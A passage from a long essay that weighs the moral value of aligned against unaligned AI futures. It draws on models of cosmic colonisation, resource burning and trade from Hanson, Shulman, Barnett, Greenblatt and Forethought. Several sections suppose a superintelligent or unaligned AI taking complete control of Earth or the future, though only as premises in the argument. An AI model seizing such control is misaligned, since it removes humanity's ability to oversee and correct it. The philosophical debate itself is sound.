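This is nearly the opposite of what would support the growth argument. Competition dictates how colonists behave at the front, but it has little effect on the aims of those who stay behind, who end up holding most of the territory. Their oases are already static while the front is still moving. An AI that wanted happy people and one that wanted paperclips could leave very different things behind, even if their ships were identical. How different depends partly on how many resources the race had used up, and Shulman's view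 that patient colonisers lose little suggests that a great deal could remain.

### Counting events instead of years

Stasis may last for trillions of years, but it doesn't necessarily contain more than growth, because clock time may not be the right measure. Hanson (2025) raised this doubt about clock time in discussing *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The review objected that their argument would condemn any descendants who change, not just AIs. Some people answered that AIs might change faster than other descendants would. Hanson replied that human culture can also change values quickly, and that he was not sure why he should care about clock time rather than the rate at which the creatures concerned experience events.

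He was talking about how fast values change, but the same thought applies to comparing growth with stasis. If what matters is what minds experience, a year counts for more when they think faster. A century of growth by AIs that think a million times faster than people would contain as much experience as a hundred million years of the same number of minds thinking at human speed.

This removes an argument for stasis but doesn't provide one for growth. Minds need energy to run, and if two populations use it equally efficiently, they get the same amount of experience from the same amount of energy, however quickly they use it. Minds that use up a star's fuel in a million years have no more experiences in total than minds that think a thousand times more slowly and make it last a billion years. So for the growth period to contain most events, it has to use most of the energy, or use it much more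 efficiently. A century on Earth could be extremely eventful and still contain a tiny fraction of all events, because it draws on the resources of a single star system.

If "events" means something narrower, such as discoveries, migrations and first meetings, then most events probably happen during growth, since people in stasis have little left to discover and nowhere new to go. But total utilitarianism gives no extra weight to novelty, so a pleasure that someone has had a thousand times before counts as much as an equally intense new one.

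### When nobody has to race

All of Hanson's results depend on rivalry. He says a strong central government could prevent it by ensuring for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality, with each of them working to stop the others from deviating. Colonisation would then be as fast or as slow as those colonists preferred.

According to Hanson, the crucial period starts when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating rapidly, it can send later, richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. This gets harder as its growth slows. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, it can no longer threaten or reward them effectively.

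A superintelligent AI that took complete control of Earth before then could prevent the race. The growth argument is therefore weakest in the scenario that many alignment researchers fear most. An AI without rivals might still expand quickly, because distant galaxies are becoming unreachable. But it could choose how hard its workers' lives would be and how many resources to use for small gains in speed. Aligned and unaligned AIs could therefore differ during growth as well as after it.

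People disagree about whether one AI could get that far. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who co-hosts a programme about AI, argued that it could not when he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026). He said the market will keep any one AI from taking control of the future because somebody has to pay for every data centre. Even if he is right about the next few decades, the growth argument works only if rivalry lasts until colonists have escaped central control.

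Shapira also debated Craig Kaplan, who designs AI systems, in *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* (2026). They disagreed about whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" AI that wants to conquer the universe. On Hanson's 2008 assumptions, the stoners could probably keep any star system they had already developed, unless Caesar was content to destroy it, but they would get few of the unclaimed ones.

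Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that colonists in Hanson's model make short hops, which gives selection many chances to act. If colonists can cross very long distances in one journey, there are few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

The number of generations can greatly affect how far one strategy outgrows another. If a strategy leaves one part in a million more descendants per generation than its rival, the effect depends on the length of each hop. With hops of ten light years, a lineage needs a hundred million generations to travel a billion light years, and the better strategy outgrows the other by a factor of about 10^43. With hops of two hundred million light years, it needs only five generations, and the advantage is five parts in a million. Hanson's argument therefore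 depends heavily on his assumption that seeds cannot reliably cross even a million light years in one hop. If that assumption is wrong, the colonists who arrive at the far end may want much the same things as those who set out.

Rivals may also have no reason to race everywhere. Wei Dai suggested to Hanson in 1998 that the pressure would apply only at the borders between competing regions, so each region might concentrate its resources there and leave its interior almost untouched. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out. In his 2008 chapter, he similarly allows that intense competition might favour groups of colonists who cooperate along a shared path and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Such groups would suffer from congestion only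 where they met outsiders, so they could waste less and still keep up with the front.

### When the total matters and when the difference does

Suppose the race does happen and growth contains most of the value in both futures. If the working lives are good on balance, a large growth phase makes it more important to prevent extinction, because extinction would forfeit the total value. If they are bad, a large growth phase makes survival less attractive.

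An AI takeover differs from extinction even if it kills every human, because the AIs go on growing. If their growth is as valuable as ours would have been, the loss from the takeover is only the difference in value between the two futures.

The total also matters when choosing between faster and slower growth, but less than one might expect. If reaching the limits takes the same amount of work at any speed, faster growth fits the same events into fewer years. The lasting gain comes from resources that would otherwise have become unreachable, which Greenblatt estimated at about one part in ten billion for each year saved.

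Work on alignment, by contrast, affects only the difference in value between the aligned and unaligned futures. Suppose the growth phase contains 99.9 per cent of the value of the aligned future and is equally good in the unaligned one. The remaining 0.1 per cent comes after growth stops, and unaligned AIs would lose all of it. Raising the chance of the aligned future by one percentage point would then gain a hundred-thousandth of the total value. That is a thousandth of the gain from lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, assuming that survival would lead to the aligned future, but it is worth as much as a hundred thousand years of faster progress. So alignment would still matter even if the growth phase contained nearly all the value, though the case for working on it instead of on survival would be weaker.

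These figures assume that growth is exactly as good in both futures, and that assumption gets harder to defend the larger the growth phase is. Let *g* be the share of the aligned future's value that arises during growth. Let *e* be the fraction of that value which would be missing under unaligned AIs, and *d* the fraction missing from stasis. The difference between the futures, as a fraction of the aligned total, is

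D / Va = *g* × *e* + (1 − *g*) × *d*

With *g* at 0.999 and *d* at 1, the stasis term is 0.001. If working lives are 0.1% worse under unaligned AIs, the growth period adds as much to the difference as losing everything after it. If they are 10% worse, the growth period adds about a hundred times as much.

Competition is unlikely to make workers' welfare similar in aligned and unaligned futures, because it selects workers only for the quality and cost of their work. If a mind that enjoys a job costs no more than one that dislikes it, designers can choose either, and only those who care about welfare have a reason to choose the one that enjoys it. If growth is most of what happens, the strongest reason to care about alignment could be its effect on the minds whose work produces the growth.

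## The case that unaligned AIs would consume about as well as aligned ones

Matthew Barnett agrees that consumption matters, but he doubts that alignment would do much to improve it. He expects people with aligned AIs to spend nearly everything on themselves, and he thinks unaligned AIs' own consumption might produce as much happiness as those people's would, or more. If he is right, the first point lowers the estimate of Sa and the second raises the estimate of Su, so the gap between them could be small or even negative.

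Barnett doesn't claim to have proved that the two futures are equally good. In the discussion under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he put the chance that alignment work is harmful by total utilitarian standards at more than 30 per cent and perhaps more than 40. He supports alignment work anyway, mainly for the sake of people alive today.

### What people do with wealth

In a 2023 post, Barnett treats alignment as an enormous gift of wealth to the people alive when it arrives. To guess how they would use it, he looked at how people spend money now. In 2019 the median American household spent most of its money on things like housing, utilities and vehicles, and 3.1 per cent on gifts and charity. He likewise expects people to settle space for a return on their investment, not to fill the universe with happy beings.

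He doesn't think AI companies would change this by building benevolent AIs, because few customers would buy them. Someone who hires a worker wants the worker to serve them, not all of humanity. Aligned AIs might obey the law and ordinary moral norms, but those norms allow whatever most people accept. Most people eat meat, for example, even though many of them privately dislike making animals suffer.

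A world of rich people who spend on themselves may be about as happy as one where they spend on each other. But few people share the total utilitarian's wish for vast numbers of good lives. Barnett notes that birth rates are falling around the world, and says he knows of no country that has tried the drastic measures strict total utilitarianism might recommend to raise them. People also like to preserve wild places, whereas an AI with no fondness for nature might build data centres on protected land and run immense numbers of conscious minds in them.

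### Whether great wealth satisfies selfish wants

Wei Dai argued in reply to the 2023 post that selfish desires are probably easy to satisfy once everyone is much richer, and that most of what is left would then go to moral aims, which can absorb any amount of resources. Barnett answered that we are already much richer than our ancestors, yet we don't obviously give a larger share of our income to charity.

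The amount people give away today fits either prediction. Suppose someone with an income of 100 spends 97 on herself and gives away 3. If her enjoyment of her own spending levels off, while she values each extra unit given to others as much as the last, she will never want to spend more than 97 on herself. If she became a million times richer, she would then give away all but about a millionth of her income. But if both wants level off at the same rate, she would give away 3 per cent at any income.

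How giving changes with wealth is better evidence, and it favours Barnett. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought find very little correlation between people's wealth and the share of it they give. They estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year. That is around 6 per cent, less than the 10 per cent that Greenblatt guessed. It is also only about twice the median household's figure, although billionaires are thousands of times richer. (The comparison is rough, since one figure is a share of investment income and the other a share of spending.)

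Forethought still thinks Dai's argument has some force. If owners decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever of their wants levels off most slowly, even if that want is weak, and it might not be a moral one. Some people may think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want twice as many blissful copies of themselves. Others may want ever more shrines to themselves, or bigger galactic art installations than a rival has. These wants are equally selfish, but to a total utilitarian who cares only about happiness, a galaxy full of blissful copies would be very valuable and a galaxy full of shrines would be worth almost nothing.

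People may also be willing to fund more together than their present giving suggests. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers aims that many owners share but each gives little weight. Suppose a million owners each care a thousandth as much about a unit spent on such an aim as about a unit spent on themselves. None would contribute alone, but if they all agree to contribute one unit, each gets a million units of the shared good, which they value as much as a thousand units of their own consumption. Forethought thinks this might work even without a contract, because if owners reason alike, each one's decision to contribute is evidence that the others will too. What the owners agree on may then matter more than how strongly they care about it. A million unaligned AIs could make the same bargain, though perhaps to fund something worthless.

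### Owners who want wealth for its own sake

Some owners may never want to spend their wealth. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, and they discussed what happens if some humans or AIs value accumulating wealth for its own sake.

Economic growth favours patient owners. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Patel and Trammell's argument that if machines can replace all human labour, property rights hold and governments redistribute little, those who invest for the highest long-term returns will gain ever larger shares of wealth, until they own galaxies. Someone who never wants to consume can reinvest everything. Altruists also have a reason to save, since they may be able to help more people later, but Forethought points out that patient investors may be selfish or have a misguided ideology. Patient owners may also not have time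 to become wealthier than others if the most important decisions are made early and are hard to reverse.

When growth stops, the value of these fortunes depends on what their owners want. If they only want to own galaxies, as a collector owns stamps, they lose nothing by letting others use the galaxies. An altruist could give such an owner the title to one galaxy in exchange for the use of several. But if the owners want a hoard of unspent energy, any use of it takes away what they value, and most of it may sit idle.

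None of this depends on whether the owner is human, which helps Barnett's case. But AIs may be more likely than humans to turn out this way. Barnett quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that comparing AIs to the corporations we create is just as accurate as comparing them to the children we raise. Christiano imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange analogue of profit. An AI that a firm has trained only to earn returns might want nothing else, whereas almost every rich person wants other things too.

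### Buying computation from people who don't want it

Greenblatt's trade argument works even if most people stay selfish. Suppose the people who hold 90 per cent of the wealth compete for status without thinking much about their values, and those who hold the other 10 per cent want to do as much good as they can. The status seekers might want the best land on Earth or the coolest-looking stars, which take little computation to enjoy. The altruists could then buy most of the computation cheaply.

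A simple model gives a rough idea of how much they could buy. Suppose all owners start with the same mix of assets, and altruists hold a share *w* of the wealth and spend all of it on computation. Everyone else spends a fraction *a* of their wealth on computation and the rest on status goods. Each buyer gets computation in proportion to what they spend on it, so the altruists' share is

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *a*)

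| Fraction others spend on computation (*a*) | Altruists' share if they own 10% | Altruists' share if they own 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

Altruists gain a great deal from trade if other people hardly want computation, but they gain nothing extra if everyone wants it as much as they do. Greenblatt thinks computation is unlikely to become the main status good unless people reflect heavily, in which case he expects them to become more altruistic. Imas's interview with Patel gives some support to a low value of *a*. He suggests that full automation would leave one kind of good scarce, which is services whose value depends partly on a human being involved. A human ballerina or barista uses almost no computation. But people who want more blissful copies of themselves would bid against altruists for computation.

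The model applies equally to AIs. If one unaligned AI in a hundred wanted to create good lives and the rest wanted little computation, half the computation would still go to good lives. So trade raises the value of both futures. It makes alignment important only if humans are more likely than unaligned AIs to include someone with the right aims. Shah's toy model assumes they are, since some humans already have those aims.

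### Whether unaligned AIs would care about happiness

Barnett considers whether an unaligned future might contain less happiness because its AIs are not conscious or do not want to create conscious beings.

Barnett argues that AIs with strange goals could still be conscious. A civilisation of paperclip makers could take conscious satisfaction in each new paperclip, much as a person might enjoy a luxury watch. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it is probably not a rare accident. Barnett adds that most leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and AIs could process information in the same way.

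That is a reasonable case against Soares's view that hardly any superintelligences would be conscious, but it relies on animals. Shah pointed out that evolution had to fit learning and thinking into one brain, whereas AI developers can separate them. Most AIs learn by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The AI never receives the error score as an input, so Shah doubted that it could experience the score as pleasure or pain. He gave about a 20 per cent chance, a number he called very made up, that something like this explains why animals need those feelings and AIs do not.

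Barnett argues that AIs will probably share our moral concepts, even if they don't share our exact preferences, because developers will train them largely on human writing. Few humans are strongly utilitarian, so AIs could easily be as utilitarian as we are. He guessed that GPT-4, then a leading model, was already more utilitarian in some meaningful sense than the average person. AIs might also lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as a preference for small families.

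Shah countered that if AIs might lack our anti-utilitarian intuitions, they might equally lack our utilitarian ones, and an AI with neither would not be a utilitarian. He added that AIs might care less about reproduction than humans do, since most humans have at least one child. When Shah suggested that empathy helps explain why some humans are utilitarians, Barnett replied that utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, whom many describe as sharing others' emotions less. Shah thought it hopeless to extrapolate from differences among humans to minds of a completely different kind. He seems right, but his objection also weakens any confident prediction that AIs would not care about happiness.

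Much of this disagreement comes from the word "unaligned". Barnett explained that he meant the AIs we would get if alignment researchers quit but companies still trained their products to be helpful and humanlike. He compared them to employees, who don't fully share their employer's goals but still fit into society. Shah said he might well agree with Barnett if he meant something like this, but would call it fairly successful alignment. Both this kind of AI and one that wants only paperclips count as unaligned here, because both have goals their makers did not intend. Barnett's argument is fairly strong for the first kind but weak for the second, so how much alignment matters depends on which kind failed training tends to produce.

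Barnett also thinks unaligned AIs could get more total satisfaction from the same resources because there might be far more of them. Alignment might make a small human population very rich, while unaligned AIs might have less each. If each mind's satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources, dividing the same resources among a million times as many minds produces a thousand times as much total satisfaction. But this assumes that AIs would want to multiply, and Greenblatt was not convinced that they would.

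Barnett's main point was that a utilitarian has little reason to value human consumption above AI consumption. His case doesn't depend on the working lives of AIs. He briefly accepted a summary that placed most of the value in those working lives, then withdrew his agreement because he has no strong view on the idea, though he finds it plausible in some scenarios.

### Wanting an experience and wanting an outcome

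Even a conscious AI might not spend its resources on experience, if Greenblatt is right that training would give it preferences about outcomes instead. An AI that owned a galaxy and wanted pleasure would have a reason to turn the whole galaxy into machinery for pleasure. If it wanted paperclips instead, it might be very pleased with a galaxy full of them, but it would be the only pleased mind there.

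Barnett thinks AIs might pursue their goals because success feels good, as humans and other animals often do. A paperclip-making AI like this would have a pleasant life, but it wouldn't fill the galaxy with pleasure unless it cared more about the feeling than about paperclips. Barnett also notes that for preference utilitarians, who count satisfied preferences instead of pleasant feelings, it may not matter whether the AI is conscious. They must still decide whether a preference about a whole galaxy counts for more than one about a single planet. If each mind's preferences count equally, devoting a galaxy to satisfying one owner is a poor use of resources.

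In a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Christiano distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether we would be glad to see its preferences satisfied, two questions that people often confuse. He thought the second mattered far more for the long-run future, because the AI's preferences will shape everything it builds. In the discussion of the essay, he added that if we wouldn't be happy for the AI to get what it wants, we probably can't count on its creations happening to be valuable, even if they turn out to be conscious. Like Greenblatt, he expected little value to arise as a side effect.

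Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs could be good successors. He imagined programmers running a simulation of Earth until evolution produced an intelligent civilisation, then showing its members the real world and handing over control. Nobody would have designed them to want what we want, but the programmers could first test whether they were decent, for instance by checking whether they would hand their own world to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. A critic replied that we understand alien societies so poorly that predicting their behaviour might be as hard as alignment. Another reader said that successors with values we liked would be aligned in the sense that matters.

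The example supports part of Barnett's case, that an AI doesn't have to obey us or come from us to use the future well. But the successors Christiano describes pass a demanding test, and he rejected the idea that we should be happy with whatever AIs we build. He thought the question of which AIs would make good successors was badly neglected, and in 2018 his best guess was that it was the most important question in moral philosophy.

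### A narrow target, whoever is in control

Humans might also use the future badly, for reasons that have little to do with selfishness. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend Forethought's view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, which they define as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They measure value by gambles, so a future is less than half as good as the best if you would rather flip a coin between the best feasible future and extinction than get that future for certain.

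The test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth and elsewhere, and are free, healthy and very happy. They have ended war and restored nature, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. On some moral views, this world would still lack almost all the value that was possible. A total utilitarian would want far more people, since we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

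People could go wrong even if they settled every galaxy. They might give digital minds too few rights, or so many that human values lose all influence. They might fill the universe with bliss when friendship and knowledge were what mattered, or the other way round. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how such mistakes compound with a toy model, in which a future's value is the product of independent factors that each fall at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile has about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good as the latter. In reality, people who got one factor right might well get others right too, so the model probably exaggerates the difficulty of reaching a good future.

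They also argue that a few uses of resources are probably far better than the rest. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds very different from ours might be capable of much better experiences. If so, someone who fills a galaxy with ordinary happiness loses most of the value it could have held.

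Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most moral views that put an upper limit on value are demanding too, even though a limit might seem to make the target easier to hit. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, our contribution is probably too small to come near it, so value still rises almost in proportion to what we add. If the limit applies only to what we add, and good and bad things count separately, misery in a tiny proportion of a vast civilisation could cancel more than half of the achievable value.

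Before studying these arguments, MacAskill thought that a future in which civilisation survives would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential. He now estimates 5 to 10 per cent, as he and Moorhouse report in *Convergence and Compromise*. If that is right, losing such a future to AIs who create nothing of value would mean a loss of 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible value, and less if they create something. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out that a small fraction of the best feasible value may still be a great deal. A future with a hundred-thousandth of that value could be wildly better than the present world.

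### How far trade could rescue the best futures

If most people don't aim at the best outcome, a few who do might still get most of it through trade. The philosopher Toby Ord gave an example of such a trade in *Moral Trade* (2015). Victoria cares mostly about animals and Paul mostly about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they value much more.

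Bargains over the cosmos could bring much larger gains. In an example from Forethought, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Some groups might share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings with plenty of both.

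Trade works less well between people whose wants never level off. If two groups want every galaxy for different purposes, neither has much that the other would accept in exchange. Groups with similar values can be the worst trading partners. Two religions that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists' share of the people with unlimited wants will be about ten times their share of the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would start with about 1 per cent of the influence among those competing for most of the cosmos, and they would also need to be right about what is good.

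Threats could make bargaining do more harm than good. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If people carry out even a few such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of the good from trade, especially on views that give suffering extra weight. Trade also fails if a majority bans what a minority most values, or if so few people hold power that none of them has the right aims. An unaligned AI that took over alone would be an extreme case, since nobody else would own anything to trade with. Trade would be more likely to work in a society of many AIs, because some of them might have the right aims.

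Forethought describes a set of views on which self-interest might be enough, even if nobody aims at the good. On these views, the value of the world is the sum of its inhabitants' well-being, goodness is a quality of experience, and anyone who has a good experience tends to recognise that it is good. Humans and AIs who pursued their own happiness might then all discover the same wonderful experiences. These views are the most favourable to Barnett's claim about selfish consumption. Forethought sees some merit in them but has little confidence in them. Even if they are true, selfish beings may not create enough others to share the experiences, and the best experiences may require a kind of mind that nobody would choose to become.

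### Whether humans agree with each other more than with AIs

The argument for aligned AI depends on humans converging on the same values as one another but not as AIs, and Forethought finds this less plausible than many people do. If there are moral truths that reflection can discover, AIs and aliens might discover them too. If there are none, humans who reflect for a very long time may end up disagreeing, because any tastes they all share are too vague to determine which of countless possible experiences is best.

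This helps Barnett's case. If AIs and humans converge, unaligned AIs could use the future about as well as we would, provided the AIs reflect and act on their conclusions. If hardly anyone converges, the future is poor by any one person's standards whether or not AIs are aligned, so alignment can add little in absolute terms. Alignment adds the most in the middle case, where humans agree with each other but not with AIs.

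However, two sets of values can partly agree. In his exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt guessed that handing the future to other humans would reduce its value, by his standards, by a factor of 5 to 20, and handing it to unaligned AIs would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 100. The human future would then be worth 5 to 20 per cent of his ideal and the AI future 1 to 5 per cent, so the gap could be anywhere from zero to 19 percentage points. Barnett asked what about the human species made Greenblatt so willing to defer to it. Greenblatt cited broad intuitions and some vague historical analysis, and said he was not hugely confident.

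Another commenter argued that total utilitarians should support alignment even if they can't tell which future is better, because humans who stay in control could still decide to let AIs spread through the universe with values of their own. Barnett objected that this argument gives special weight to the judgement of one species, and that other beings will replace the present generation anyway, whether they are our descendants or AIs. Greenblatt thought preserving this option was valuable only to the extent that humanity is willing to use it well. If Barnett is right that people will spend almost everything on themselves, they may never use it.

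## How much is used up before growth ends

How well anyone uses resources after growth ends matters only if growth leaves some to use. People who disagree about how much would be left are often picturing different kinds of resource. Sunlight is a flow, which arrives at a steady rate and is lost if nobody captures it. Hydrogen is a stock, so it can be saved for later, but whatever is burned during growth is no longer available afterwards. Growth uses very little of a flow. How much of a stock it would use depends on how wastefully colonists race and how late they stop.

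### If resources are a flow

As an illustration, suppose output doubles every *T* years until it reaches a plateau and stays there. Each doubling period produces half as much as the one after it, so the sum of everything that came before the plateau is finite. It equals

*T* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 *T*

years of output at the plateau. If output doubles every fifteen years, all earlier production comes to less than 22 years of plateau output, and a stasis of a single century would contain more than four-fifths of everything ever produced. Faster growth makes the growth phase smaller still. With a doubling every two weeks, it would be worth about three weeks of stasis.

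Expansion through space is slower, so it accounts for a larger share of total output. If colonists spread at a constant speed and output rises with the cube of time, the growth phase produces as much as the plateau does in a quarter of the time. Ten billion years of expansion would then produce as much as 2.5 billion years of stasis. The smallest stars should burn for trillions of years, and if stasis lasted one trillion, growth would account for about 0.25 per cent of all output.

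The real universe is expanding, which makes distant journeys longer. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that colonists who keep up a constant speed would get to half the galaxies within their reach in 30 billion years, to 90 per cent in 60 billion and to 99 per cent in 100 billion. Even if every one of those galaxies produced at full rate for the whole hundred billion years, growth would contain only 9 per cent of output before the end of a trillion-year stasis, or 1 per cent if stasis lasted ten trillion. (Bright stars burn out long before dim ones, so the plateau would really slope downward, and growth's share would be somewhat larger.)

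These figures overstate growth's share, because they count everything that happens anywhere while the frontier is still moving. Most of that happens in places that have already stopped growing. Suppose each colony spends its first 10,000 years launching ships and then stops competing to expand. In the ten-billion-year expansion, colonies in their first 10,000 years would produce only about four millionths of the growth phase's output. The rest would come from older colonies, whose owners could use it as they liked.

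### If resources are a stock

Ord notes that a star radiates less than 0.1 per cent of its mass over its life, whereas matter can turn 5.7 per cent of its mass into light as it falls into a black hole. Colonists who could exploit this would have more than fifty times as much energy as the stars would ever emit as light. They could save this energy until growth ends or use it earlier to get ahead of their rivals.

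To see how much a race might burn, suppose that colonists who have covered a fraction *x* of the distance to the final frontier burn a share 1 − *x*ⁿ of whatever they reach. At the start they burn everything. At the very edge they burn nothing, because there is nowhere further to race to. A larger *n* means that they keep racing hard until later. A thin shell at *x* contains a share 3*x*² d*x* of the total volume, so the share of all resources burned is

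∫₀¹ 3*x*² (1 − *x*ⁿ) d*x* = *n* / (*n* + 3)

| *n* | Share burned halfway out | Share burned nine-tenths of the way out | Share of the total burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 61% | 75% |
| 27 | almost 100% | 94% | 90% |

If colonists expand outward in a sphere, the region within half the final radius holds only an eighth of the volume, so they could waste everything they found there and still leave seven-eighths of the total. Growth uses up most of the resources only if colonists keep spending nearly everything they reach on the race to expand until late in the expansion.

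This illustration also assumes that early colonists burn everything they reach. If they can burn at most a share *b*, the total falls to *b* × *n* / (*n* + 3), and when *b* is tiny it hardly matters when they stop. Neither Hanson's 1998 model nor his later one estimates *b*, although the 1998 model's title, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", suggests that it is large. Both models are compatible with colonists at the front burning nearly all of a star system or less than a millionth of it.

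### How much is within reach

The accelerating expansion of the universe sets the outer edge of the sphere. According to Ord, anything leaving now at the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives almost the same distance, 16.6 billion light years.

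Ships would travel slower than light. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* how far a probe could travel if it accelerated once and then coasted.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

(They counted only bright galaxies, which is one reason why their totals are lower than Ord's.)

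Faster probes therefore reach many more galaxies, up to a point. A civilisation that launches at 99 per cent of the speed of light instead of 50 can reach about 36 times as many. Going faster still adds much less. By the figures in *Space races*, a probe travelling at the speed of light would get only 15 per cent farther than one launched at 99 per cent, which adds about half as many galaxies again. Slow probes can make up some of the difference by stopping to refuel and accelerate again. One launched at half the speed of light gets 86 per cent farther if it does this once every billion years. However, stops take time, and *A causal limit* treats every delay as reducing the maximum distance.

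Estimates of how much of this matter is usable are much less certain than estimates of how much exists. About 98 per cent of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. If later generations did learn to collect it, a larger share of resources would be used during stasis, because colonists in a hurry would probably have left it alone.

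### Patient colonists against locusts

Even if most of the stock survives the race, it might end up in the hands of those with worse values. In 2012, Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with many people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and the lives they produce are much less good or even bad. If the Locusts were certain to take nearly everything, there would be little point in having good values. But if the two sides split the universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians got it all.

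Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. They can behave like Locusts until they have settled the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then start using resources for happiness. Until then, the only extra thing they need to carry is the instruction to switch.

He estimated how much that instruction would slow a probe. A probe that can cross space and build more probes needs an AI to run it, maps of the sky and a vast technical library, which together might take up many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). A description of what to do after colonisation might add a billionth to that. The probe could carry even less, just an order to obey later messages from home. Most of the probe's mass is machinery and shielding, and only a small part is data, so the extra load might slow the Eudaimonians by about a trillionth. By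 the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance events, such as hitting a meteorite or meeting an awkward gap between stars, might delay a probe much more.

The reachable universe ends after some billions of light years, which is too short a distance for selection for speed to give the Locusts almost everything. If space went on forever, even a trillionth would be too much. If the two civilisations started ten light years apart, then after a trillion trillion light years the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would long since have surrounded them and taken almost everything beyond.

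Shulman thought that the limit would also reduce waste. Early in the race, it might make sense for colonists to take apart whole solar systems to build multistage rockets, or to turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes that help the leaders go a trillionth faster for a while. The Eudaimonians would do this too when it left more resources for good lives in the end. But the benefit of a faster ship depends on how many unclaimed systems lie ahead of it, and that number falls as the universe fills up, so nobody has a reason to burn the last systems to be colonised. This is an argument for a low *n* in the stock calculation.

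Hanson largely agreed in a comment under Shulman's post. He wrote that anyone who controls a large share of the early frontier can end up with a large share of whatever is left unburned. But he thought the necessary patience would take a lot of foresight and self-control, and he pointed to Hanson (2008), which discusses those who stay behind. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

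Other readers were less convinced. One asked whether Locusts would win by sending out more probes instead of faster ones. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would also put probe-building first. Another commenter listed further conditions for the argument to hold. The goals must not mutate into ones that do better at the front, which Shulman thought error-correcting codes could largely prevent. Somebody must choose to build probes that create happiness, despite gaining nothing from it. And the owners of a system must be able to defend it with few resources, or they will have to spend everything on weapons to survive.

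Shulman conceded that the need to guard a system might interfere with an owner's plan to draw energy from it slowly over trillions of years. But an owner under threat could use the energy quickly and still get a good deal of value from it. The expansion of the universe would also limit the threat. According to Ord, each group of galaxies will be permanently out of reach of the others in about 150 billion years, so owners would then have to fear only neighbours within their own group.

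The argument depends on current cosmology, especially on dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe. Physicists describe dark energy by a number, *w*, which is exactly −1 in the standard model and within about 10 per cent of that according to observations. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, colonists could only ever reach a finite number of galaxies. If *w* were above −1/3, they could reach galaxies without limit, and even a trillionth would eventually matter. Ord thinks that they would then meet other civilisations on all sides, which might stop the race anyway. If *w* were below −1, dark energy would tear the universe apart after a finite time, and stasis might be much shorter.

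Shulman's case seems strong on its intended point, that good values need not be a handicap. It is less informative about how many resources each side ends up with. While Eudaimonians copy the Locusts, they will waste as much as the Locusts do. Two equally matched sides could therefore waste most of the resources and each get half of the little that remains.

### What a race would burn

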